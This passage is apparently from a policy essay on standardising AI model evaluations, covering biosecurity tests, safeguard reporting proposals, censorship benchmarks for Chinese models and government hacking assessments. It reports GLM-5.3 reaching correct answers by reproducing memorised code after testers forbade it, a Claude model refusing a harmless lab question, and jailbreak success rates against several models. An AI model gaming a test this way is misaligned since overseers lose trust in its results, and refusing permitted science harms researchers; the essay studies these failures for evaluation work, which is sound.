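Each B is a model's score on a benchmark, and each β is a weight that researchers estimate from earlier trials. Testers would then forecast a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores and run a full trial only if the forecast was worrying. For laboratory work, though, estimating the weights requires results from many models of differing ability, and participants in the one large trial had a mixture of models from a single summer.

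Britain may be able to pay for more trials. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. One of the lab's aims is to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

### How developers reach a judgement

Developers have to decide on safeguards without waiting for this evidence. Anthropic added stronger protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. Ho and Berg largely agreed with the decision but did not think the evidence showed that amateurs could succeed.

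Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with new ones that could do more damage. In its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed CB-2. According to The Irish Times, Fable 5 passes most biology and chemistry questions to an older model, Opus 4.8, as a precaution.

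Anthropic's staff have to combine many results and decide whether the help those results indicate is significant enough to meet either threshold, because neither is a score on a test. Another company could judge the same results differently.

Outsiders have trouble checking such judgements. Ho and Berg found that published benchmarks made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's biological evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. The companies often described the rest so thinly that readers could not tell what they measured. For example, Anthropic ran a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and it seemed to treat a fivefold improvement as a sign of significant extra risk. People with only the internet scored 25 percent, so a fivefold improvement would mean scoring 125 percent, which is impossible if the scale stops at 100. Anthropic did not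 give the scale's range.

Ho and Berg also point out that developers have an incentive to test too little, because a worrying result could require costly safeguards. They found no published biological evaluations from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Their review dates from June 2025, so it does not cover the laboratory trial, which has since partly addressed their complaint that nobody was testing physical skills.

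### A standard for reporting, and an audit

STREAM, a checklist for the reports that developers publish with new models, is the most developed attempt to make biological test results easier to check. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues drew it up after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society (*STREAM (ChemBio)*, 2025). A developer that follows it explains which threat a test is relevant to, how it built and scored the test, how it got the best performance out of the model, and how human experts did on the test. The developer also says what result would have changed its conclusions.

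STREAM covers only how developers report chemical and biological benchmarks. A developer could satisfy every item by describing a poor test perfectly, but readers could then see that the test was poor.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the checklist with three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across the three reports, eight of the 23 criteria were fully met, eight were only partly met, and seven were not met at all. No report gave a sample question, a full account of how the testers prompted the model, or a concrete description of evidence that would have proved its conclusions wrong.

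Individual tests scored lower than this combined figure. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one of its tests and 8 of 22 for another, while Google DeepMind never met more than 5 of 19. All three auditors had helped write STREAM, so they were applying their own standard, though they invited the companies to object. The companies had published their reports before STREAM existed, so the audit shows gaps in what they disclosed but doesn't show that they broke any promises. Since Reed and colleagues chose these reports partly for their detail, other developers were probably disclosing less.

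### Comparing safeguards as well as abilities

Even a perfect report on what a model can do does not show whether its safeguards work. In 2026, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, proposed a way to compare safeguards. Its report, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, makes seven recommendations under four principles.

The first principle is that results should be comparable across companies. Developers would report how their safeguards perform on shared benchmarks, with separate figures for each category of biological risk and for harmless questions that the safeguards wrongly block. They would also report in a standard way how easily people can get around the safeguards and how the model performs when they do.

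The second principle is to account for how people access the model. The same model may have different safeguards on different platforms, so a developer would report on each major platform separately. If developers applied this to open weights, they could no longer present results from a filtered service as if they also covered the downloadable model.

The third principle is that safeguards must change over time. A developer would say in advance how it will strengthen its safeguards as the model's biological uplift grows, even if the model stays within the same capability tier. It would also report how it reassesses its safeguards after new findings.

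The last principle protects legitimate science. As models become more capable, developers would give vetted researchers special access and would add other oversight if they relaxed the models' restrictions for these users.

There is good reason to count the harmless questions that a model refuses. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) reports that a researcher asked several models about a technique for preparing patient samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while the older Opus 5 and four leading open-weight models answered. A test that counted only blocked questions would have scored that refusal as a success. This was one question, and one colleague graded the answers, so it does not show how often such refusals happen.

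GovAI concedes that its recommendations are incomplete. Evaluations today mostly examine safeguards in the model itself and neglect access controls and monitoring. GovAI outlines a framework that would combine all three into "safeguard levels" for different kinds of attacker. The Frontier Model Forum says that measuring how well safeguards resist new attacks is an open research problem.

### One model with two scores

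OpenAI's o3 has received two different VCT scores. OpenAI got 59 percent with a version of the test in which the model chooses one correct answer. SecureBio later got 44 percent with its recommended version, in which the model has to identify every correct answer. The questions also differed slightly. If two developers reported these scores for different models, the first model would look better at virology, and so more dangerous, even though the gap could come entirely from the test versions.

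Guessing helps much more in the easier version. A model that picks one of five options at random is right 1 time in 5. If it has to decide separately whether each option is correct, it gets all five right by chance only 1 time in 32, because there are 2⁵ possible combinations.

The easier version also failed to show o3's improvement over its predecessor, o1. OpenAI reported a score of 59 percent for both models. On SecureBio's version, o1 scored 35 percent, nine points below o3.

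Suppose both developers in the example offer a filtered service, and the second also publishes its model's weights. The first says its filter blocks 98 percent of dangerous biology questions, and the second says its filter blocks 90 percent. These hypothetical figures have the same weakness as the VCT scores, because each developer wrote its own questions. The first filter might also block one harmless question in ten. The next table shows what the two proposals would add.

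| What a reader needs to know | What the developers would disclose | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the VCT scores are comparable | The question format, scoring method and number of questions | STREAM |
| Whether 59 percent is a high score | How human experts did, and under what conditions | STREAM |
| Whether refusals lowered a score | Which safeguards were on during the test | STREAM |
| Which filter works better | Results on a shared set of dangerous and harmless questions | GovAI |
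| What a determined user could get | How easily people bypass the safeguards, and what the model can do afterwards | GovAI |
| Whether the results cover the download | Separate results for the service and the weights | GovAI |

STREAM would show a reader that the two VCT scores should not be compared, but it would not make either developer rerun the test. GovAI's proposal would do more to make scores comparable because both developers would use the same questions. Somebody would still have to write those questions and keep them secure.

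### How much has to stay secret

Developers, like governments, have reason to keep biological test questions private, since a leak could help an attacker or spoil the test. Some participants in a study by Zhang and colleagues found questions from two public benchmarks online, and the researchers stopped collecting data for one of the benchmarks early.

But secrecy also makes results hard to interpret. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. Reed and colleagues note that readers could not tell whether the questions tested recall of facts or the ability to plan. They suggest publishing one sample question with any dangerous details removed. If information is too sensitive to publish even in this form, McCaslin and colleagues recommend showing it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and including that body's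 statement in the report.

Much of what developers left out was not dangerous. An attacker gains nothing from knowing how many times a developer ran a test, how experts scored on it or whether its scale stops at 100. Developers have good reason to withhold dangerous questions, but that does not justify leaving out these details. They could meet most of STREAM's criteria with little risk to security.

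Making scores comparable is harder, because developers must use the same questions or tests shown to be equally difficult. The most practical solution is for an outside organisation to keep one secret test and run it on every model, much as SecureBio did when it retested o1 and o3. The organisation would need developers' cooperation to test closed models.

Developers in several countries would also have to trust the organisation. A Chinese company that failed a secret American test could not check whether the questions were relevant or the marking was fair, and an American company would have the same complaint about a secret Chinese test. If an institute in the company's own country could also inspect the questions, the company would have less reason to suspect the result, but the questions would be more likely to leak.

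## Whether factual accuracy can be part of a common standard

Factual questions seem easier to share than questions about pathogens, because anyone can look up the answers and a leak would not help an attacker. Remler, in Just Security, argues that ideological alignment with a foreign adversary is measurable too. Tests that people loosely call accuracy tests measure three things: errors about settled facts, refusals to discuss a topic, and agreement with a government's position. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another.

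### One question, scored three ways

For years, China and Nepal would have given different answers to a test question about the height of Mount Everest. A Chinese survey in 2005 put the rock summit at 8,844 metres, while Nepal used 8,848 metres, which included the snow on top. In December 2020 the two governments announced a joint figure of 8,848.86 metres.

A factual test compares the model's answer with an answer key. A refusal test records only whether the model answered. A test for official lines checks the answer against a list of positions a government holds or has held, such as China's old figure for the height of Everest.

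| Model's answer | Factual test | Refusal test | Test for China's old figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,849 metres | Correct | Answered | No match |
| 8,611 metres (the height of K2) | Wrong | Answered | No match |
| "I can't discuss that" | Not attempted | Refused | No match |
| 8,844 metres | Wrong | Answered | Match |

In 2015, a Chinese tester might have marked 8,844 metres as the correct height of Everest and a Nepali tester might have marked it wrong, although both countries relied on competent surveys. Today the correct answer is also the official one in both countries, so agreeing with a government isn't in itself a sign of distortion. A model that refuses to answer does well on a test for repeating official lines, even though it tells the user nothing.

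### How a benchmark counts mistakes and blanks

AA-Omniscience, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis released in November 2025, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as health, law and software engineering. The company drew them from academic and industry sources. A model gains a point for each right answer, loses a point for each wrong one and gets nothing for declining to answer:

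index = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and declining earns 0, a model that gets 50 of 100 questions right and 50 wrong scores 0. A model that gets 40 right and 10 wrong, and declines the other 50, scores 30. An answer with probability p of being right is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

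Only three models, all American, scored above zero at the benchmark's launch. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 4.8. Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon reached 13 because it answered many more questions correctly. But of the questions it did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 88 percent instead of declining.

The gap between countries' models is smaller on exam-style tests that score only the share of right answers, such as GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 91.4 and 90.4 percent on GPQA Diamond, compared with 90.9 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 95.5 for GPT-5.5. Each figure has a standard error of about two points. These tests give a blank no more credit than a mistake, so they don't measure whether a model declines to answer when it should.

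Refusals can also make a model seem to know less than it does. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that its R1 model scored 63.7 percent on a set of short factual questions in Chinese, while its older V3 model scored 68.0 percent. The company blamed the lower score on safety training that made R1 refuse some questions, and said that R1 would otherwise have scored above 70 percent. A shared standard should therefore require developers to report right, wrong and declined answers separately. Developers and testers could do this without agreeing on political questions.

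### What CAISI measured in DeepSeek and Kimi

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models and four American ones. According to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, it included 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, in English and Chinese. CAISI found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with such narratives in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*).

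CAISI built the evaluation's private benchmarks with academic institutions and other federal agencies, but its public summary does not identify who wrote the political questions or chose the narratives. This omission matters more than it would for a mathematics test, because a Chinese model would probably score worse on a list focused on Tiananmen than on one focused on trade statistics.

CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, in four languages. CAISI's "CCP alignment score" is the percentage of the party's talking points that a model's answer agrees with, averaged across questions. Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26 percent in Chinese, similar to DeepSeek R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. The score was 7 percent in English and minimal in Spanish and Arabic. These figures are not directly comparable with the September figures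 because CAISI had expanded both the set of questions and the list of narratives.

Kimi K2 Thinking scored 89.3 percent on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, close to GPT-5's 89.8. A general factual benchmark would therefore not have revealed what CAISI found when it tested the model in Chinese.

The score that CAISI calls a measure of censorship counts agreement with the party's talking points, so a model that refused every question would seem to score zero and look uncensored. Kimi K2 Thinking's low English score shows that it seldom repeated those points in English, but not how often it declined to answer.

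Remler writes that CAISI has found ideological alignment deepening with every new Chinese model, in Mandarin, English and other languages. The Kimi result does not support such a broad claim. CAISI's more recent evaluations don't help settle the matter, because those of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 report no results on censorship, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) focuses on hacking.

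*Controlling information in the age of AI* describes another test, in which three Chinese chatbots were given more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics. Their answers in English, French and Japanese were almost identical to those in Mandarin. The models were different from those CAISI tested, and the method also differed because CAISI runs the downloaded weights without the filters that a chatbot's operator may add.

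*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that a model's answers can depend on who hosts it. On 100 questions about topics sensitive in China, DeepSeek-R1's answers differed significantly from those of a group of mostly Western models, but the answers of a copy hosted by Amazon did not. On questions sensitive in the United States, neither version differed significantly from the group. The audit has no answer key, so its scores show only how unusual a model is within the comparison group, and a group of Chinese models could have given a different result.

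### Separating political refusals from general caution

A model that refuses to discuss Tiananmen may be avoiding criticism of Beijing, or it may avoid all discussion of governments killing protesters. To tell these apart, *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) matches each question about China with a similar one about another country's conduct. For example, it pairs Tiananmen with the 1970 shootings at Kent State University in Ohio, and Xinjiang with the wartime internment of Japanese Americans. For 29 of its 32 pairs, at least one Chinese model censored the question about China but not its counterpart. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash answered all 64 questions neutrally.

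The events in each pair differ in scale and in how recent they are, so the matches are imperfect. But two governments could use this method without agreeing on what happened at Tiananmen, because a tester only has to decide whether the model answered.

A model may refuse a question or deny a fact even when it has the relevant knowledge. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) used GPT-5.2 to write 80 questions on each of 12 topics likely to be censored in China. The researchers kept those on which Alibaba's Qwen3-32B produced the most falsehoods. Models from Qwen, DeepSeek and MiniMax often refused, deflected or made false claims on such topics, but sometimes answered correctly. Because the researchers chose difficult questions, the results are a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would get a false answer. They do suggest that more factual training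 would not fix the problem, since the models already have much of the knowledge.

### What the Estonian and CrowdStrike findings show

*Chinese artificial intelligence distorts perceptions*, a chapter of the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's 2026 annual report, looks for political influence in DeepSeek's answers outside the usual Chinese topics. It reports that DeepSeek gave fairly neutral accounts of Estonia's independence in 1991 but more evasive answers about recent events. When asked whether Estonia's foreign ministry had ever criticised China, DeepSeek described good relations and mentioned no criticism, while Western systems gave specific examples.

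When the service asked about Russia's attack on Ukraine, about 80 percent of DeepSeek's answer was Chinese talking points, although the question did not mention China. An answer about Donbas used "we" when giving Beijing's position. The service concludes that DeepSeek was copying official statements, but a model trained on many such statements could also produce this wording without copying a particular one.

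The chapter gives no sample size or scoring method, so it cannot show how common such answers are. It also quotes DeepSeek's descriptions of its own guidelines, which are poor evidence because chatbots often describe themselves inaccurately. But the examples show distortion by omission, which a benchmark of short factual questions would miss. Each sentence in DeepSeek's reply about Ukraine could accurately report what China says, and the reader would still learn little about the attack.

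CEIAS, a Central European think tank, reports in *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* that on politically sensitive topics in other countries, Kimi switched to Chinese official messaging in about one answer in three, and DeepSeek in about one in four. This depended more on the topic than on the country. Language can also matter. CEPA, an American think tank, describes an audit of only seven questions by the non-profit Policy Genome, in which DeepSeek's answers about the war in Ukraine were largely accurate in English and Ukrainian, but several of its Russian answers supported the Kremlin's claims or added misleading details.

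*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, describes a larger experiment that tested the security of code rather than the accuracy of factual answers. Researchers gave 50 programming tasks to DeepSeek-R1 and varied irrelevant details about the customer, such as its business or location. They tried 121 variations of each task and repeated each prompt five times, sending 30,250 prompts in total. An AI judge rated the security of the code. On 85 answers that a person also rated, the judge identified vulnerable code with 91 percent accuracy.

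Without any of these details, 19 percent of the code had serious vulnerabilities. When the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share was 27.2 percent, an increase of about 43 percent. The researchers found statistically significant effects for several politically sensitive details, including mentions of Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. But the largest of 121 results probably overstates the true effect, because chance helps determine which result is largest.

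CrowdStrike also found that R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases, sometimes after planning a complete answer. The researchers ran the downloaded weights, so no outside filter caused these refusals. They do not know why the code got worse and think it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to sabotage anyone. They suggest that political training may have led R1 to associate these groups with bad things and so to give worse responses when prompts named them. A factual benchmark would not have caught the drop in code quality, whatever its cause, so buyers should test a model on the work they want it to do.

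### What Beijing and Washington require

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require services to "adhere to core socialist values" and prohibit content that could incite subversion of state power or undermine national unity. They also require providers to improve the accuracy and reliability of their models' output. A service needs approval from the internet regulator before it opens to the public, and TC260's pass marks for acceptable answers and refusals help make the political duties testable.

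Some Chinese benchmarks count the official account as factual knowledge. China Media Project's *How AI Is Tested for Loyalty* (2025) examines C-Eval and CMMLU, two question sets on which DeepSeek, Qwen and other Chinese models report scores in the 80s or 90s. Their makers reasonably wanted to correct a bias towards Western languages and values, but the sets also cover what a model should know to discuss China's political system "correctly" in Chinese. A model could lose marks on such questions for an answer that an American tester would consider accurate.

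The American rules cover less. An executive order of July 2025 directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It cites diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma that models should not favour. The order applies to both American and foreign models, but only when an agency buys them. In guidance from December 2025, the White House budget office asks suppliers for documents about their models and a way for users to report bad outputs, but it sets no minimum standard for neutrality.

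Critics can fairly object that a government is not being neutral when it names one ideology as its example of bias. The AI Action Plan, published the same day as the order, directed CAISI to check Chinese models for alignment with Communist Party talking points and NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risks. Models from outside China can also have a political or personal slant. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) discusses CrowdStrike's findings alongside the extravagant praise that Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, had given Musk that month.

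The American order still differs greatly from the Chinese measures, which apply to every AI service offered to the public in China and require support for the state's values. But both governments use procurement or licensing to influence how models discuss politics, so neither would be trusted to judge the other's models.

### What a common standard could include

For a pass mark, it is mostly true that governments can standardise tests of settled facts but not tests of official positions. Chinese and American rules both call for accuracy, and TC260's requirements treat content that seriously conflicts with scientific common sense as a risk in medical information services. Experts from the two countries could probably agree on the correct dose of a common drug, much as China and Nepal agreed on the height of Everest.

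Negotiators would have difficulty agreeing on which facts are settled. Historians have ample evidence that Chinese troops killed protesters in Beijing in 1989, but no Chinese regulator would accept a test with a question about it. If negotiators left out all such questions to get an agreement, a model that denied the killings could pass the common test. Buyers should then treat a pass as evidence of the model's accuracy in science and medicine, and look for other evidence of its accuracy in history.

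Western testers can also mistake a political position for a fact. *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit* (Lin and Sadeghi, July 2025) reported that five Chinese chatbots failed to provide accurate information 60 percent of the time when tested on false narratives promoted by Beijing. The claims it counted as false included "Taiwan is a part of China" and the claim that there is no Taiwanese president. The second is easy to check, because Taiwan elects a president. The first is a claim about sovereignty, on which the United States government takes no formal position. A fair test would ask the model to explain who governs Taiwan and who disputes its status.

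On topics where the Chinese government has an official line, the two governments' requirements are incompatible. A Chinese service can break the law by giving an answer that CAISI would consider accurate, and a model that follows the law closely would do badly on CAISI's test. A developer could reduce this conflict by making a model answer differently in different languages. Kimi K2 Thinking's scores fit this pattern, whether or not Moonshot intended it. A common test in English would then leave people who use the model in Chinese with more heavily censored answers.

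Governments could still share a method for measuring whether models repeat official positions, without setting a pass mark. Testers could list the official positions of many governments, including their own, and report how often a model adopts each one in each language. They could also count how often a model brings up a government that the question did not mention, as DeepSeek did with Ukraine. This would require testers to judge whether a passage answers the question, but not to agree about who is right. Buyers could then decide how much political slant to accept.

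Such a report would apply only to the version tested. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove official guidance from them. According to CEPA, the study tested models from ten companies, and none of the companies had a model completely free of it. But Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a DeepSeek model that claimed there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps and a model derived from it that acknowledged the evidence. A company that adapts a Chinese model therefore can't assume that its product has kept or lost the original's official guidance.

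### Which harms factual testing could reduce

Factual tests are most useful when people rely on a model in good faith. A hospital could reject a model that often gives wrong drug doses, and a publisher could avoid one whose errors would spread through thousands of automatically written articles. A shared test would also let a buyer in a country without its own testing institute compare American and Chinese models.

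But a knowledgeable model doesn't always make its users better informed. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to public interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,298 people in Britain assessed medical scenarios. Working alone, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9 percent of cases. People using the same models identified them in less than 34.5 percent of cases, no better than a control group using any method they chose. These models are now old, but the result is a good reason to test medical advice with patients as well as with exam questions.

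Factual tests do much less to prevent deliberate misuse. They measure whether a model answers questions correctly, but a propagandist can supply a lie and ask the model for 500 versions of it. The model's accurate knowledge can even help the propagandist, since a convincing lie usually contains real names, dates and places.

*InfoOps Bench* (2026) tests whether 19 models will mass-produce lies by asking them to do so. Its results show that political censorship can look like a safeguard. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96 percent of requests based on benign political claims but only 18 percent of those based on claims critical of China, although such claims appear in mainstream Western reporting and human rights documentation. Claude Opus 5 complied with 70 percent of the benign requests and 83 percent of those critical of China. A standard that counted every refusal as protection against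 propaganda would therefore give DeepSeek credit for refusing to help people criticise Beijing.

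## What tests of Chinese models have found, and who changed course

Since 2025, government institutes, security firms and one American competitor have tested whether Chinese models will help with dangerous requests, such as breaking into a computer network. A model may do this even if it refuses to criticise Beijing. The testers mostly agree that the leading Chinese models refuse dangerous requests less often than the best-guarded American ones and are only months behind in ability. The size of the gap they find depends a good deal on how they set up the comparison.

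### What DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 refused

The September 2025 evaluation that produced CAISI's DeepSeek censorship scores also tested the models' safeguards. Its 19 benchmarks compared the DeepSeek models with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. When testers combined overtly malicious requests with a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94 percent of them. NIST reports a rate of 8 percent for the American reference models. The 8 percent figure combines several models, so it does not show how gpt-oss, the only American model in the comparison with public weights, performed. Comparing DeepSeek with gpt-oss alone would have separated the effect of a model's origin from that of its openness.

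Zhipu's GLM-5.2 looked better in the results CAISI published in July 2026, a month after the model's release. For one test, CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with hacking, each with a clearly stated malicious purpose. It sent the requests as written, then again with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on the model. GLM-5.2 refused most of them with and without the jailbreak, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed.

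A second test gave GLM-5.2 ten longer tasks that required building an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. The model refused none of them. Ten tasks is a small sample, but a model with a 25% chance of refusing each task would refuse none of the ten only about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056). CAISI concludes that the safeguards work mainly when the request is openly malicious. A regulator who set a pass mark only on the first test might therefore approve a model that refuses nothing on the second.

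In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions much more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI scored only whether the model answered and how much relevant detail it gave, and did not check whether the answers were correct. A model that made up a protocol could therefore score as badly as one that gave a correct protocol. The result is evidence of the model's willingness to help, and should be paired with a separate test of its biological knowledge.

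SaferAI, a non-profit, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it. This probably doesn't contradict CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 turns down most malicious requests, since a task without a stated bad purpose is closer to CAISI's second test. The biology tasks were also dual-use, so legitimate scientists need the same help. Answering all of them is a worrying sign in a capable model, but refusing all of them would also hinder legitimate research.

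### Why a download and a service can give different results

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers. It did not test the model on Zhipu's service or any other host's, and it warns that results there might differ, especially for safeguards. To check that it had set up the model properly, CAISI reproduced two of the scores Zhipu had published.

The American models in the safeguard tests ran as ordinary customers get them, with their developers' filters on. GLM-5.2 ran without a filter, because someone running the weights privately would not have one. The tests fairly compare what a misuser would face, but they don't measure how well each company trained its model to refuse. Two developers might each train a model to refuse 70 percent of dangerous questions, while one also runs a filter that catches 80 percent of the rest. That developer's service would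 answer 6 percent of the questions and the other's downloadable model would answer 30 percent, although the training was equally good.

CAISI ran its capability tests on versions of the American models without filters. The hacking scores of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 therefore come from versions the public can't use, although their refusal scores come from the public versions. In all its tests, CAISI left in place the refusals trained into the weights, so its GLM-5.2 results are a minimum for what someone willing to alter the model could get.

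Testing through the developer's service has different limits, because the tester sees the effect of any filters the developer runs, and the developer can change those filters without telling anyone. Fangcun AI, a safety company in Beijing, tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash this way in October 2026. Its results are a good guide to what DeepSeek's own customers get, but they are less informative about how the model behaves on a private machine.

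Small differences in test settings also affect scores. CAISI found that maths scores for GLM-5.2 fell by 5 to 10 percent without a prompt that Zhipu recommends. On ExploitBench, a public test of exploit-building, the same model scored 21.4 percent in CAISI's July report and 24.4 percent in a joint British and American assessment published six days later. A three-point difference matters little when the best models score above 70, but it could determine whether a model close to a pass mark passes.

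### How close Chinese models come on hacking

That joint assessment covered Kimi K3 and was, according to Just Security, UK AISI's first standalone assessment of a Chinese model. Moonshot had released K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. The two institutes reported on July 23. They covered only hacking and ran a reduced set of tests because of the model's hosting setup.

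Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and scores how far it gets towards a working exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent and the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never achieved the most severe outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, while the leading American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Even if K3 could do this for 7 percent of such flaws, it would have about a 5 percent chance of failing on all 41, so the result is weaker evidence against occasional success than against frequent success.

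UK AISI and CAISI also tested K3 in a simulated company network, on a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. They report that K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders and did not penalise actions that would set off alarms, so a real company would be harder to attack. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

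The Decoder suggests that K3's hacking scores are weak because Moonshot may have trained the model on Claude's outputs, which American officials have accused it of doing. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would contain few examples of advanced hacking. If this is right, a safeguard in one country would have limited the abilities of a model built in another. That limit would be fragile, though, because a developer can also teach a model hacking directly.

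Zhipu did so within weeks. GLM-5.3, announced on August 14, 2026, uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 with further training. Zhipu had the model practise security tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench in Zhipu's own tests, more than double GLM-5.2's score but well behind the 78 percent of Anthropic's Mythos 5. Japan's AI Safety Institute later ran its own tests and also found that the model's ability to develop attack code had more than doubled, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

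GLM-5.3 can look nearly equal to American models or far behind them, depending on which American model a tester compares it with. In Anthropic's tests, it developed working attacks in 12 percent of attempts, compared with 14 percent for Mythos. The security firm Irregular, which ran the released weights, found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, but GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar test. The Straits Times reported both comparisons in *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

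Irregular also found that success rates can mislead. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 reached correct answers by reproducing computer code from memory after testers had told it not to. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that a test that checks only the final answer would count these as real successes.

To reduce their dependence on any single test or rival, CAISI and UK AISI estimate how many months a model is behind the American frontier. CAISI gives each model a capability level θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

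p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

It then fits the levels to results from many benchmarks. On its published scale, a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model has an even chance at a task, a model 400 points higher would succeed about 91 percent of the time. The lag is the time since an American model first reached the same level.

| Chinese model | Tester | Ability | Approximate lag |
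|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Overall | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Overall | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI | Hacking | 4 months |

The DeepSeek figure comes from Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The six-month figure for GLM-5.2 is the time between its release and that of GPT-5.2, which CAISI considers similar. UK AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the lag on hacking seems to have shortened. CAISI's estimate for Kimi K3 is less certain than the others because it comes from ExploitBench alone.

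The lag is roughly how long defenders have to prepare after a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model and before anyone can download a model that has it. It also limits how long a test result stays useful. A buyer or regulator who relied on the July report about GLM-5.2 would have had an outdated picture of Zhipu's models by the end of August.

Governments have published much less about biology. The British and American assessments of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 dealt with hacking, and CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 did not measure accuracy. The evidence on the strongest Chinese models is therefore weakest on biological misuse, a danger that both Chinese and Western risk lists recognise.

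### Two American models that also failed

Tests of a wider range of models suggest that weak safeguards are not only a Chinese problem, though American officials often present them that way. Remler, in Just Security, cites a DeepSeek model that complied with all of CAISI's hacking and scam requests, while its American counterparts refused almost all of them. But the American models in these comparisons come mostly from OpenAI and Anthropic.

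FAR.AI, a research organisation, tested the flagship models of four American companies in July 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests, which used 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 assembled by experts. The harmful requests covered five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. The researchers called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75 percent of the requests in at least one area.

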